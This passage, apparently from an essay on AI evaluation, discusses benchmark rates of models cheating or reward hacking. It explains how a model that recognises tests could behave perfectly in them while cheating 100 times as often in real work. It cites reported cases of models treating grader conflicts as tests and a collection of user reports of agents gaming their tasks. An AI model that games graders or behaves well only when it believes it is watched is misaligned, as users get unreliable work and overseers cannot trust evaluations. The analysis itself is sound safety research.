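| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |

The models faced the same benchmark, so the shortcuts it invited can't fully explain differences this large. Developers' training choices probably matter a great deal. A low score can also mean that a model failed to find a shortcut, but this is unlikely for models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra.

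An average over 25 scenarios can hide a lot of variation. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A model that scores 18.6% must have cheated in at least five scenarios.

A low rate of cheating in tests is good evidence that a model doesn't have a strong habit of cheating in similar situations. It is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't have a goal concerning the grader, because a model with such a goal will behave well whenever it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour. Suppose one model is honest but takes a bad shortcut in 0.8% of all runs. Another cheats in 80% of runs when it thinks nobody is checking for cheating, but it recognises 99% of the test runs as tests and behaves perfectly in those, so it also cheats in 0.8% of test runs (0.01 × 0.8). In real work where it expected no such check, it would cheat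 100 times as often as the honest model.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models can't memorise them from training data, but a model might still recognise the kind of situation. In an online discussion, one commenter pointed out that Claude models often correctly identify a scenario designed to tempt them, and act accordingly. Bronson Schoen, who worked on the o3 experiments, replied that this was because of Claude's safety training. Højmark and colleagues show a transcript in which a model decides to side with users because it thinks graders will reward that. GPT-5.5 similarly treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and gave the user's preferred answer, so the right answer in such cases is not evidence of the right motive.

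Further training against cheating may not remove the ambiguity, because a model that correctly predicts its grader, like an evaluation simulator, gets full reward on every new example. The model may only learn more about which situations its developers check.

Reports from users avoid some of this problem, because the agents were doing real work. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. A language model sorted them into categories and labelled 217, or 6%, as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the incidents, and the people who post about AI agents on programming sites aren't typical users. The collection also has no count of the runs in which nothing went wrong, so we can't infer from the 6% how often agents cheat. Its most serious gap is that it misses the cases that matter most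 here, in which an agent cheated so convincingly that the user had nothing to report.
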